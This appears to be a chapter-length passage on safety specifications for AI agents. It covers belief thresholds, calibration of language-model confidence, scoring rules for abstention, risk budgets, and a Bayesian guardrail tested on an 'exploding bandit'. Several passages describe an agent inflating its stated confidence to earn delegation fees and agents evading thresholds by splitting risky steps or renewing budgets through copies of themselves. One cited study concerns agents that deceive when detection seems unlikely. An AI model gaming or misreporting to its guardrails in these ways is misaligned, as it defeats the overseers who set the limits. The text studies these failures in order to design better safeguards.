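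The pooled intervals printed in the paper do not support this. The lowest probability of moving to state 3 is 0.0003 from state 1 and 0.0018 from state 2. At these values, the system avoids state 3 for two steps with probability 0.9997 × 0.9982, or 0.9979, and for 150 steps with probability of about 0.85. The lower bound on the probability of reaching state 3 within 150 steps is therefore about 0.15, so the formula is false. With agent i's own intervals, the bound would reach 0.99 after 29 steps. The gap arises because pooling turns three lower bounds of at least 0.05 into one of 0.0003. The checking procedure is sound, but its verdict can depend strongly on how a designer combines several sources of uncertainty.

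The second step picks new probabilities each time, so it assumes the true probability can change from one step to the next. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, show that this assumption can change the result when an agent can't see the full state. In their example, a dented blade makes a delivery drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability, while wind makes it drift with a probability that varies.

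Suppose a barrier covers a shaft, and each minute it slides to its other position with an unknown probability between 0.1 and 0.9. A robot that can't see the barrier plans to cross after two minutes. If the sliding probability is the same in both minutes, the barrier will be covering the shaft then with probability at least 0.5. If the sliding probability can change, it might be 0.9 in the first minute and 0.1 in the second, and the probability that the shaft is covered falls to 0.18.

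EIPCTL has no operator for β, so it can't express the belief threshold rule. For a range of priors, the designer can use a simpler method. As in the check for a single prior, the designer compares the probability that the room is empty and the robot reads "empty" with 0.95 times the total probability of an "empty" reading. The difference between the two is a linear function of the prior, so if the rule holds at both ends of the range, it holds everywhere in between. At a prior of 0.6, the rule fails because 0.570 is less than 0.580. At 0.9, it holds because 0.855 is greater than 0.822.

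### Meeting the rule by being overconfident

A range of priors protects the designer only if it contains the true value. Suppose the robot assumes a prior of 0.8 but works in a building where half the rooms are empty. After each "empty" reading, it calculates a probability of 0.974 that the room is empty and enters. This follows the rule as applied to the robot's own probabilities, but only 90.5% of its entries are safe.

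| Per 1,000 doors | What the robot's prior predicts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 780 | 525 |
| Collisions | 20 | 50 |
| Share of entries that are safe | 0.974 | 0.905 |

Zamir and Moses's theorem doesn't cover beliefs calculated from a wrong prior, so it doesn't rule this out. An inspector could detect the error without opening a door, because the sensor reads "empty" much less often than the prior predicts.

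A stricter threshold does not solve the problem either. A robot with a prior of 0.999 would enter even after an "occupied" reading, because its belief would still be 0.982. In general, when a specification refers to the agent's own probabilities, the agent can satisfy it either by acting only when the action is safe enough or by overestimating how safe its actions are.

Experience may not correct the mistake. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyzes an agent that deceives if it thinks the chance of being caught is below some critical value. If the agent considers only chances below that value, it keeps deceiving in the long run, even though the true chance is above it and honesty would serve the agent better. Similarly, a robot that considers only priors between 0.7 and 0.9 will enter after every "empty" reading, even if it has worked in many buildings where only half the rooms were empty.

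### How confident language-model agents are, and how often they succeed

Nobody writes down a prior for an agent built on a language model. The probability the agent states when asked is the closest thing to a belief that others can inspect, and researchers have compared these stated probabilities with outcomes.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) in effect tested the belief threshold rule at θ = 0.5, where "safe" means that an attempt will succeed. In August 2026 they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis and estimate its probability of settling each one, which had to be at least 0.5. The model then worked on them for about three weeks, and the proof checker Lean verified the solutions. Thirteen problems dropped out because they were already solved or badly stated, which left 87.

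The model's probabilities implied that it would find about 54 solutions, but it found 9. The figures also show what would have happened if the model had attempted only problems that met a higher threshold.

| Threshold on stated probability | Problems that pass | Average stated probability | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87 | 0.62 | 9 (10%) |
| 0.6 | 45 | 0.70 | 7 (16%) |
| 0.7 | 26 | 0.76 | 6 (23%) |
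| 0.8 | 9 | 0.83 | 3 (33%) |

Raising the threshold helps, because the model did better on the problems it rated more highly. Even at a threshold of 0.8, though, the success rate is well below the one-half the original threshold was meant to ensure. The numbers are small, several of the solved problems were closely related, and the study covers one model in one field, but a gap of 54 to 9 is still far too large to be bad luck.

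Overconfidence also affects agents that use their probabilities sensibly. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine contracts for programming tasks. A model that accepted a contract gained a dollar if it succeeded and lost a dollar if it failed, so accepting was worthwhile whenever the probability of success was above one half. They chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them, and repeated the series 512 times.

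The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its estimates after repeated failures and roughly broke even, no better than if it had accepted every contract. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and made money. It did this mostly by becoming more cautious, and got no better at telling which tasks it could do. These are older models, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning where a model had it.

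Newer models show the same tendency in a setting closer to the robot's. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including versions of GPT-6.1 and Claude 5.5, on 100 household tasks in simulated rooms. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or undid an earlier step. All eight models were generally overconfident about both their progress and the final outcome. In one case, the simulator made the agent drop bread it was supposed to eat. The model inferred from its empty hand that it had finished eating, and reported progress with 88 percent confidence although the bread was visible on the floor.

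The bias is not universal, however. *AgentTime* (2026) found that when models estimated their own scores on programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overestimated, while Claude Opus 5 underestimated most of the time, typically by more than 10 percentage points. Underconfidence can make a robot too cautious. If it uses a prior of 0.5 in a building where 80 percent of rooms are empty, it always stays outside after a single "empty" reading, although 97.4 percent of those entries would have been safe.

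### Whose prior the specification should use

One argument for using the agent's own probabilities is that they are the only ones it can act on in situations the designer never modeled. A language-model agent that has just read through a large program may also have relevant information that no designer could list in advance. And a rule about the agent's own probabilities is a useful test of whether the agent refrains from actions it considers too dangerous.

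If the rule uses the designer's prior, the agent can't loosen the rule by becoming more confident. That prior is also fixed in advance, so other people can examine it, compare it with records and replace it with a range. It may still be wrong. A simple robot usually gets its prior from its designer, so the error in the half-empty building could have been the designer's. But an assumption is easier to find and correct when it is written down than when it is implicit in a trained model.

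The designer's prior is the better choice for a safety rule, and the designer can still use the agent's stated confidence by treating it as one more sensor reading with its own record of accuracy. If a model has succeeded in a third of the cases where it estimated an 80 percent chance of success, another estimate of 80 percent supports a probability of about one third.

Researchers already make corrections of this kind. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents estimate the probability that code changes written by the same model were correct, on 100 difficult tasks. GPT-5.2 Codex gave an average estimate of 73 percent, but only 35 percent of the changes were correct. Asking it to look for bugs first reduced the typical gap between confidence and success from 0.42 to 0.30, while a simple statistical correction of the original estimates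 reduced the gap to 0.01. Yang and colleagues fitted a similar correction on some of their household tasks, and it reduced the error on other tasks for all eight models.

Correcting the estimates brings them closer to actual success rates but doesn't make them better at separating successes from failures. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure only 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. After correction, most estimates must therefore lie fairly close to the overall success rate of 35 percent. Hardly any action would then meet a threshold of 0.95, so the agent would need better evidence, such as test results, before it could act.

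The record of accuracy also has to come from the same model in similar conditions. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their success on command-line tasks. On one benchmark, the strongest model overestimated its success by 13 percentage points and the weakest by 38. A correction fitted to the weakest model would make the strongest far too cautious.

An agent's incentives also change once reporting a high probability earns it permission to act. In an experiment reported in *The Confidence Game* (2026), a language-model agent earned a fee when a user delegated a task to it. The experimenters told the agent its true probability of being correct on each task, so it did not have to estimate it. The agent still reported high confidence on 56 percent of the hard tasks, where that probability was low. A correction based on an agent's accuracy when nothing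 depends on its answers may therefore stop working once the threshold rule is in force.

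## Exams with a stated confidence target: how costs set the threshold

The examples so far have mostly used θ = 0.95 without explaining why the threshold should be 0.95 rather than 0.9 or 0.999. The right threshold depends on how bad mistakes are. Exams are the simplest case, because the penalties are in points and the examiner can announce them.

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75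 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at t = 0.9. Some human exams, such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties and explained them in the instructions.

A penalty for errors can reverse the ranking of two models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 factual questions of the SimpleQA test. The model o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, it would score −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini would score −5.

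### Why the penalty makes t the best threshold

If an answer is correct with probability q, the expected score for giving it is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive when q is above t and negative when q is below it. Since "I don't know" scores 0, answering is better exactly when q exceeds t. At q = t the two options are equally good, so the rule can require either "more than t" or "at least t".

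| Probability of being correct | Expected score at t = 0.5 | At t = 0.75 | At t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A threshold lower than t would add answers that lose points on average, and a higher one would drop answers that gain points on average. This holds for each question separately, so t is the best threshold for any mixture of easy and hard questions. C. K. Chow analyzed the same kind of rule in 1970 for recognition systems that can decline to classify an input.

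An examiner can create the same incentive without negative points by giving t points for "I don't know", 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If t is 0.75, a candidate should answer only when the chance of being correct is above 0.75, because saying "I don't know" earns 0.75 points for certain.

A candidate can reach an accuracy of t without following the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) states the goal as an accuracy, among answered questions, of at least the target. Suppose an exam with t = 0.75 has 100 questions that a candidate would get right with probability 0.95 and 100 with probability 0.6. Answering all of them gives an expected accuracy of 0.775, which meets the goal, and an expected score of 155 − 3 × 45 = 20. Answering only the easier hundred gives 95 − 3 × 5 = 80. The accuracy goal is a success-rate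 constraint, so good decisions can offset bad ones, as with the robot that sometimes entered after an "occupied" reading. Under the scoring rule, each answer whose probability of being right is below t lowers the expected score.

### What models do with a stated target

In their 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring on every SimpleQA question and tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more often as t rose, but at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9 they all scored worse than a model that never answered.

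Other tests have found that models respond even less to the stated penalty. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that an error would lose them between 0.1 and 100 points. At 100 points, answering is worthwhile only above a confidence of about 0.99, yet the models still answered almost everything. The researchers then decided for each model when to answer, by comparing its stated confidence with the best threshold for the penalty. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models listed. GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.688 to −0.004 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But none of the ten scores rose above zero, because the models' stated confidence was too high.

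A model that abstains often may still not be following the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, November 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models. At t = 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should never reduce abstention.

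Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers. At a stated probability of 80 percent, a model should answer if t = 0.5 and abstain if t = 0.9. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but raising the threshold still hardly changed their decisions about ordinary questions.

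The wording of the instruction also matters. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that an instruction that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5 percent of the time until the threshold reached 80 percent. Of the 20 paraphrases they generated, 13 produced abstention rates above 80 percent when the threshold was 100 percent.

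Training can help, but when an earlier team rewarded a model with the exam's own scoring, using a different t each time, the model's behavior hardly varied with t. He et al. trace this to a common training algorithm, which samples several responses to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If half the responses are right and half are wrong, the results are +1 and −1 whether an error loses 1 point or 9, so the size of the penalty has no effect.

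Their fix leaves out the division and shrinks all the rewards at high targets, because otherwise the largest penalties would dominate training. This scaling doesn't change when answering is better than abstaining, since it multiplies the rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions by the same positive number. As the target rose from 10 to 90 percent, a small model trained this way went from abstaining on about 19 percent of questions to about 49 percent. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent, still short of the 90 percent target. A larger model almost always met its targets when the researchers pooled eight benchmarks, but on one of them, a set of obscure factual questions, its accuracy fell short by 37 percentage points on average.

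The evidence favors enforcing a threshold with a separate program over relying on an instruction. In Moon's tests, an external threshold on corrected confidence estimates let through 46 percent of answers at t = 0.5, 17 percent at 0.75 and 4 percent at 0.9. The accepted answers were 71, 82 and 89 percent accurate, respectively. But an external threshold is only as good as the estimates it uses. When the estimates were corrected using one set of questions and tested on a more obscure set, the external threshold at 0.75 scored worse than never answering.

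### From points to gains and losses

For actions in general, suppose acting brings a gain G if it is safe and a loss L if it is not, while doing nothing brings neither. With belief β in safety, the expected value of acting is βG − (1 − β)L. This is at least zero when

β ≥ L/(G + L)

In the exam, G = 1 and L = t/(1 − t), so the threshold is t. The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. θ is 0.95 when the loss is 19 times the gain, 0.99 when it is 99 times the gain, and 0.5 when the two are equal. Anyone who sets θ = 0.95 for every action therefore treats every failure as 19 times as bad as the corresponding success is good.

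Doing nothing can have a cost of its own. As Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, notes, an agent's options may include abstaining, which can carry a negative value, or a safe default with a predictable result. If not acting costs c whatever the state of the world, acting is at least as good when βG − (1 − β)L ≥ −c, so the threshold falls to

β ≥ (L − c)/(G + L)

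If c is larger than L, acting is better at any belief, because even the bad outcome is preferable to waiting.

The robot at the door illustrates how much the threshold varies between tasks. The values below are in arbitrary units, and the loss covers everything that goes wrong if the room is occupied.

| Task | Gain if the room is empty | Loss if it is occupied | Cost of staying out | Best threshold |
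|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver a parcel | 1 | 19 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Deliver it with a slow, padded robot | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Deliver it with a forklift | 1 | 999 | 0 | 0.999 |
| Close a leaking gas valve | 1 | 19 | 10 | 0.45 |

A fixed threshold of 0.95 suits only the first task. After an "empty" reading, the belief is 0.974, so the forklift enters, at an expected loss of about 25. In the building where half the rooms are occupied, the same reading gives a belief of 0.905, so every robot stays out. The padded robot then misses an expected gain of 0.81, and the robot at the gas valve takes a guaranteed loss of 10 to avoid an expected loss of 0.9.

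The cost of waiting may also depend on whether acting would be safe. Let A be how much better acting is than waiting if acting is safe, and B how much worse it is if acting is unsafe. The best threshold is then B/(A + B). Suppose the gas harms nobody unless someone is in the room, so that staying out costs 10 only if the room is occupied. Then A is 1 and B is 19 − 10 = 9, so the threshold is 0.9. It was 0.45 when waiting cost 10 in both cases. A specifier who says only that "inaction is costly" leaves out when the cost applies, which can double θ.

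A third option changes the threshold again. Suppose the parcel robot can ask a guard who always knows whether the room is empty, and asking carries a loss of 0.2. Asking beats doing nothing if β is at least 0.2. Entering without asking is best only if the expected loss from a collision, 19(1 − β), is at most 0.2, which requires β to be at least about 0.989. The robot with a belief of 0.974 should enter if its only alternative is to leave, but it should ask first if it can.

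### Risk over many acts

A threshold strict enough for one act may be too lax for a long task, as it was for the robot with twenty rooms. If each of 25 steps has an independent 0.1 chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful step is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93.

If the risks aren't independent, the total risk could be anything from 0.1, if one hidden fault would make all the acts fail together, to 1. A specifier who doesn't know how the risks are related can add them up. Their sum, called the union bound, is an upper limit on the total risk. To keep the total at or below 0.05 over 25 acts, each act can have a risk of at most 0.05/25 = 0.002, so θ must be at least 0.998.

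| Threshold for each act | Chance of harm in 25 independent acts exactly at the threshold | Union bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 0.998 | 0.049 | 0.05 |

At the low risks that matter for safety, the union bound is only slightly more cautious than the exact figure for independent acts.

Whether the accumulated risk calls for a higher threshold depends on what the specification is meant to limit. If losses add up, the threshold for each act is still L/(G + L), however many acts there are. The parcel robot gains about 0.49 on average from each entry at a belief of 0.974, so it gains about 12 on average from 25 such entries, even though the chance of at least one collision is 48 percent. Someone who wants a collision to be unlikely over the whole run has to add that requirement separately, because the expected-value calculation does not include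 it.

The threshold also rises if the first failure ends the task, because the agent then risks all the value it could still have gained. If that value is V, and the agent can skip an act and continue, the threshold becomes (L + V)/(G + L + V). With V = 10, the parcel robot's threshold rises from 0.95 to about 0.967. At the last door, V is 0 and the threshold returns to 0.95.

### A threshold per act or a budget for the run

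The specification can give the agent a risk budget of 0.05 for the whole run instead of a fixed limit of 0.002 for each act. Each act uses up 1 − β, the probability the agent assigns to the act being unsafe, and the agent must refuse any act that would take the total above 0.05.

When the conditions of Zamir and Moses's theorem hold, we can apply it to each act in a run. The expected number of harmful acts then equals the expected sum of the doubts. If the doubts in a run never add up to more than 0.05, the expected number of harmful acts is at most 0.05, and so is the probability of at least one harmful act.

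Suppose a task has 24 steps with a risk of 0.0005 each and one step with a risk of 0.03. The total is 0.042, so a budget of 0.05 permits the whole task. A threshold of 0.998 on each step blocks the difficult one, which may make the other 24 pointless. If a task instead has 40 steps with a risk of 0.002 each, the threshold permits them all and the union bound on harm rises to 0.08, while the budget stops the agent after 25 steps. An agent can also get around a threshold on single acts by dividing a risky operation into many small steps, but this doesn't help under a budget, which counts their total risk.

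A budget also has weaknesses. An agent can use it up on trivial acts and have nothing left for an important one. The budget can also run out halfway through an operation that is dangerous to leave unfinished, so the agent needs to reserve enough to end the operation safely. The specification must define a run carefully, or an agent could renew its budget by starting a new run or passing the work to a copy of itself. A budget also allows the agent to impose the entire 0.05 risk on one person, so a good specification would often limit the risk of each act as well, for example to 0.01.

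### Fixing the number or deriving it

Kalai and colleagues argue for a fixed threshold on practical grounds. Ideally, the penalty for an error would reflect the harm it does, but that harm depends on the problem, the application and the users, so developers are unlikely to agree on it. A stated threshold allows objective grading even if it is arbitrary. An auditor can also compare a model's accuracy and errors at several thresholds without knowing anyone's utilities.

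A fixed θ also has a basis in decision theory, for an agent that cares about the result it can guarantee with high probability instead of the average result. Simeone describes such an agent as maximizing *value-at-risk*, the highest value that an action attains with probability at least 1 − α. In this sense, acting guarantees the gain G if β ≥ 1 − α and only −L otherwise. If doing nothing is worth zero, the agent therefore acts exactly when β ≥ 1 − α, whatever the sizes of G and L. This keeps the threshold fixed, but it also means that with α = 0.05 the agent accepts a 4 percent chance of a death as readily as a 4 percent chance of a broken vase.

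The values of success and failure are hard to estimate, but a rough ratio is often enough. If a failure is between 10 and 40 times as bad as a success is good, the threshold is between 0.91 and 0.98, which rules out both 0.5 and 0.999. A greater danger is that whoever supplies the figures can choose them to get the answer they want. If the parcel robot could set its own values and claimed a gain of 10 instead of 1, its threshold would drop from 0.95 to 0.66.

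Some institutions avoid the problem by giving no number. Criminal courts require proof "beyond reasonable doubt", and judges in England and the United States generally discourage jurors from turning this into a percentage. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means convicting an innocent person is ten times as harmful as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91, but a court that adopted this figure would be announcing that it accepts convictions with a 9 percent chance of error. Kalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's published guidance for its models only ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Every threshold strictly between 0 and 1 is consistent with that ranking.

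A program that compares β with θ needs a numerical threshold, whereas jurors can apply a standard without one, although nobody can then check whether they required 0.9 or 0.99. It is better for people to derive the number from costs in advance, separately for each class of action, and to prevent the agent from changing it during a run. A software agent might have one threshold for reading files, a higher one for changing them and a still higher one for deleting backups. Each would come with a written estimate of the gain, the loss and the cost of waiting, so that an auditor could test the agent against the number and other people could dispute the estimate.

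## The exploding bandit: blocking actions when the true risk is unknown

Once people have chosen a threshold, a separate program, the guardrail, can enforce it by estimating the risk of each action the agent proposes and blocking those whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold. The estimate depends on a theory of how the world works, and many theories may fit what the agent has observed. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how a guardrail can limit the risk under the true theory without knowing which theory that is.

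They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows who. Suppose nine of the ten members put the probability that an action causes harm at 0.01, and the tenth puts it at 0.5. The average is 0.059, so a guardrail that compares the average with a limit of C = 0.1 permits the action, even though it has an even chance of causing harm if the tenth member is right.

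This average is the agent's belief β in harm, under a prior that covers both which theory is true and the chance events within each theory. The belief threshold rule with θ = 0.9 therefore permits the action too. Over many worlds drawn from the prior, actions like this one would cause harm 5.9 percent of the time, which matches β. But the agent acts in only one of those worlds, and if the minority theory is true there, about half of such actions will cause harm until the agent learns that its beliefs were wrong.

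Using the highest estimate on the committee would solve this, because the true theory's estimate can't be higher. But with enough theories, almost any action is dangerous according to at least one of them. Bengio and colleagues therefore take the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible given the data. The hard part is defining "plausible" so that the true theory always qualifies.

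### Independent observations

A theory's posterior is its probability given the agent's observations. It is proportional to the theory's prior times the probability of those observations under the theory. The posterior of the true theory converges to 1 if the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the true theory has a positive prior, the theories can be listed one by one, and no two theories make the same predictions.

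Suppose a robot starts with two theories about a building, that half the rooms are empty and that 80 percent are. It can see inside each room it checks. If the first theory is true, the odds in its favor grow by a typical factor of 1.25 per room, or a factor of about 800 after 30 rooms.

For this case, the guardrail can multiply each theory's posterior by the probability of harm it gives, then use the harm probability from the theory with the largest product. Once the true theory has a higher posterior than any other, this estimate is never too low, because a theory with a lower posterior can have a larger product only if it gives a higher probability of harm. For example, if the true theory has posterior 0.6 and gives a harm probability of 0.2, its product is 0.12. A theory with posterior 0.3 has a larger product only if it gives a harm probability above 0.4.

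Before that point, the rule can badly underestimate the risk. If the truth has posterior 0.1 and a harm probability of 0.5, the rule selects a rival with posterior 0.9 and a harm probability of 0.1, and the estimate is a fifth of the true risk. The theorem guarantees a time after which this no longer happens, but the agent cannot tell whether that time has come.

### Observations that depend on the agent's choices

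An agent that chooses later actions based on earlier results does not get independent observations. The posterior probability of the true hypothesis may then never approach 1, but it is still unlikely to fall very far.

To see why, let w be the true theory's current posterior. Let p(z) be the true theory's probability for the next observation z, and let m(z) be the average of all the theories' probabilities for z, weighted by their posteriors. By Bayes' rule, the true theory's posterior after observing z is w × p(z)/m(z), and the inverse of this is m(z)/(w × p(z)). The expected inverse is the sum of p(z) × m(z)/(w × p(z)) over all z that can occur. The p(z) cancels, which leaves the sum of the m(z), divided by w. Since the m(z) add up to at most 1, the expected inverse is at most 1/w, its current value.

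The inverse posterior therefore behaves like the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from by holding it. Such a price can multiply by 20 with probability at most 1/20, because otherwise buying it and waiting would be profitable on average. In general, for any δ between 0 and 1,

P(the posterior of the truth never falls below δ × its prior) ≥ 1 − δ

If the true theory starts with a prior of 0.01 and δ is 0.05, then with probability at least 0.95 its posterior never falls below 0.0005. Bengio and colleagues show that this bound can't be improved much. Suppose the true theory gives a possible first observation a probability of 0.05, and its only rival gives it a probability of 1. If that observation occurs, the true theory's posterior drops from 0.01 to 0.000505, and it stays there if the two theories make the same predictions from then on.

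### The plausible set

The guardrail can use a number α between 0 and 1 to select the plausible theories. It ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior. A theory is in the plausible set if its posterior is at least α times the sum of its own posterior and the posteriors of all theories ranked above it. The following example has five theories and one proposed action.

| Theory | Posterior | Fraction compared with α | Probability of harm |
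|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.158 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.040 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.90 |

With α = 0.1, the set contains the first three theories, and the highest estimate among them is 0.05, so a guardrail with C = 0.1 permits the action. With α = 0.02, the set also includes theory 4, the highest estimate rises to 0.40, and the guardrail blocks the action. With α = 0.5, only theory 1 is left, and the estimate is 0.01, well below the average of about 0.044 over all five theories. A large α therefore makes the guardrail less cautious than the belief threshold rule.

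The main theorem is that if

α < δ × the prior of the true theory

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is in the plausible set at every step. The highest estimate in the set is then at least as high as the true risk, at every step and for every action. The proof combines the two previous results. The truth's posterior stays at or above δ times its prior, which is more than α, and the fraction in the table is never smaller than the posterior itself. The argument adapts a theorem from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), where an agent imitates a human demonstrator and takes each action only with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it.

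The condition on α depends on the prior of the true theory, which nobody knows without knowing which theory is true. The designer therefore has to decide how low a prior the guardrail should allow for the true theory. If there are 1,024 equally probable theories, a 95 percent guarantee needs α below 0.05/1024, or about 0.00005. A common kind of prior halves a theory's weight for every additional bit in its description. If the true theory takes 100 bits to describe, α has to be below about 4 × 10⁻³².

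Data can reduce a posterior very quickly, even below such a tiny α. In the example of the two buildings, the wrong theory's posterior would fall below this value after about 325 rooms. Theories that predict the same observations as the truth and differ from it only about harm remain a problem, because no amount of data reduces their posteriors relative to the truth's.

### Ten arms and an explosion

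To test these guardrails, Bengio and colleagues used a game they call the exploding bandit. A bandit, named after the slot machine, is a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several arms with unknown payoffs. This game has ten arms and ten features, and each arm has a random selection of the features. The agent can see which features each arm has, but doesn't know whether a feature is worth 1 or 0. An arm's average reward is the total value of its features, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

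Each episode lasts up to 25 steps, but the bandit explodes and the episode ends if a reward exceeds a limit of about 4.1. This limit is the average reward one would expect from the best arm, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous.

| Average reward of the arm | Chance that one pull causes an explosion |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.45 |
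| 5 | 0.81 |

Each theory in this game is a hypothesis about which of the ten features are worth something, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 theories, all with the same prior. The agent updates its posterior exactly after every pull and tends to choose arms with a high expected reward. A guardrail removes any arm whose estimated risk exceeds C, and the episode ends if it removes all ten arms. The four guardrails tested differ in how they estimate risk.

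| Guardrail | Estimate of the risk |
|---|---|
| Cheating | The risk under the true theory, which a real guardrail would not know |
| Averaging | The average over all theories, weighted by their posteriors |
| Largest product | The risk under the theory with the largest product of posterior and risk |
| Plausible set | The highest risk under any theory in the plausible set |

The averaging guardrail is the belief threshold rule with θ = 1 − C. The rule based on the largest product has no guarantee in this game, because its theorem assumes independent observations and the agent's choices here depend on what it has learned.

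Over 10,000 episodes for each setting, the cheating guardrail almost eliminated explosions when C was small, but they were common at C = 0.1. At that limit, the guardrail permits arms with an average reward of 2, and pulling such an arm 25 times causes an explosion about 35 percent of the time. With the averaging guardrail, there were no explosions at small C and many at larger C, and the agent generally earned less reward than with the cheating guardrail.

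The plausible-set guardrail's behavior depended strongly on α. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything, so deaths were frequent. Reward increased with the extra risk up to a point, but at C = 0.1 and high α, agents died so early that reward fell again. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, even at larger values of C, and both deaths and reward were low. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward and sometimes the reverse. The largest-product guardrail was about as cautious as the plausible-set guardrail with a low α.

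The first step shows why the guardrail rejects so many arms. All 1,024 theories are then equally likely, and any α small enough to give a guarantee puts all of them in the plausible set. Under one of them, every feature is worth something, so at C = 0.1 the guardrail permits only arms with at most two features. In about 57 percent of episodes there is no such arm, and the episode ends before any arm is pulled. The averaging guardrail permits arms with up to four features, and at least one such arm is available in 99 percent of episodes. But it estimates the risk of a four-feature arm at about 0.07, while the true risk is 0.45 in the one case in sixteen where all four features are worth something.

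Continuing to play doesn't necessarily help the cautious agent. When it pulls a permitted arm, it learns nothing about features that arm lacks, so the theories under which the other arms are dangerous can stay plausible for the whole episode.

A separate test measured how often the plausible-set estimate was at least as high as the true risk, for an agent that chose arms at random and could not die. At larger values of α, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees, but the guarantee is empty there. With 1,024 equally probable theories, it disappears once α reaches about 0.001. For actions with a true risk of 0.5, a large α usually led to an underestimate. The high overall rate came from less dangerous actions, so it obscured the failures that matter most, as can happen with a success-rate constraint.

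This game gives little reason to prefer the plausible-set guardrail to the belief threshold rule. When α is small enough for a guarantee, the agent hardly acts, and when α is moderate, the guarantee no longer holds and the two rules perform about the same. But the game favors averaging, because it draws the features' values from the same prior that the agent uses. The plausible-set theorem covers every true theory whose prior is large enough relative to α, even if that theory is atypical of the prior. That protection matters more when designers have reason to distrust their prior.

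### Overcaution, missing theories and false records

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. A simple theory may fit any amount of data and still class harmless actions as harmful, and the theorem doesn't limit how far the guardrail can overestimate risk. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behavior. In the exploding bandit, a mentor could show the agent that an arm with six features is safe, which the agent could not learn by itself because the guardrail would stop it from pulling that arm. This is probably the most promising remedy, but it only covers kinds of action that a mentor can demonstrate safely.

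All the guarantees also require the true theory to have a positive prior, just as a range of priors has to contain the true value. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only the theories that it lands heads 60 percent of the time and 40 percent of the time. The agent's posterior never converges, because it comes close to certainty in one theory and then in the other, infinitely often. If the data are independent and there is no such tie, the posterior concentrates on the theory closest to the truth, even when the true theory is missing. But "closest" means best at predicting the data, and a theory can predict ordinary observations well while being wrong about a rare disaster. Since a complete theory of the world is too large to work with, Bengio and colleagues hope to derive bounds from partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong.

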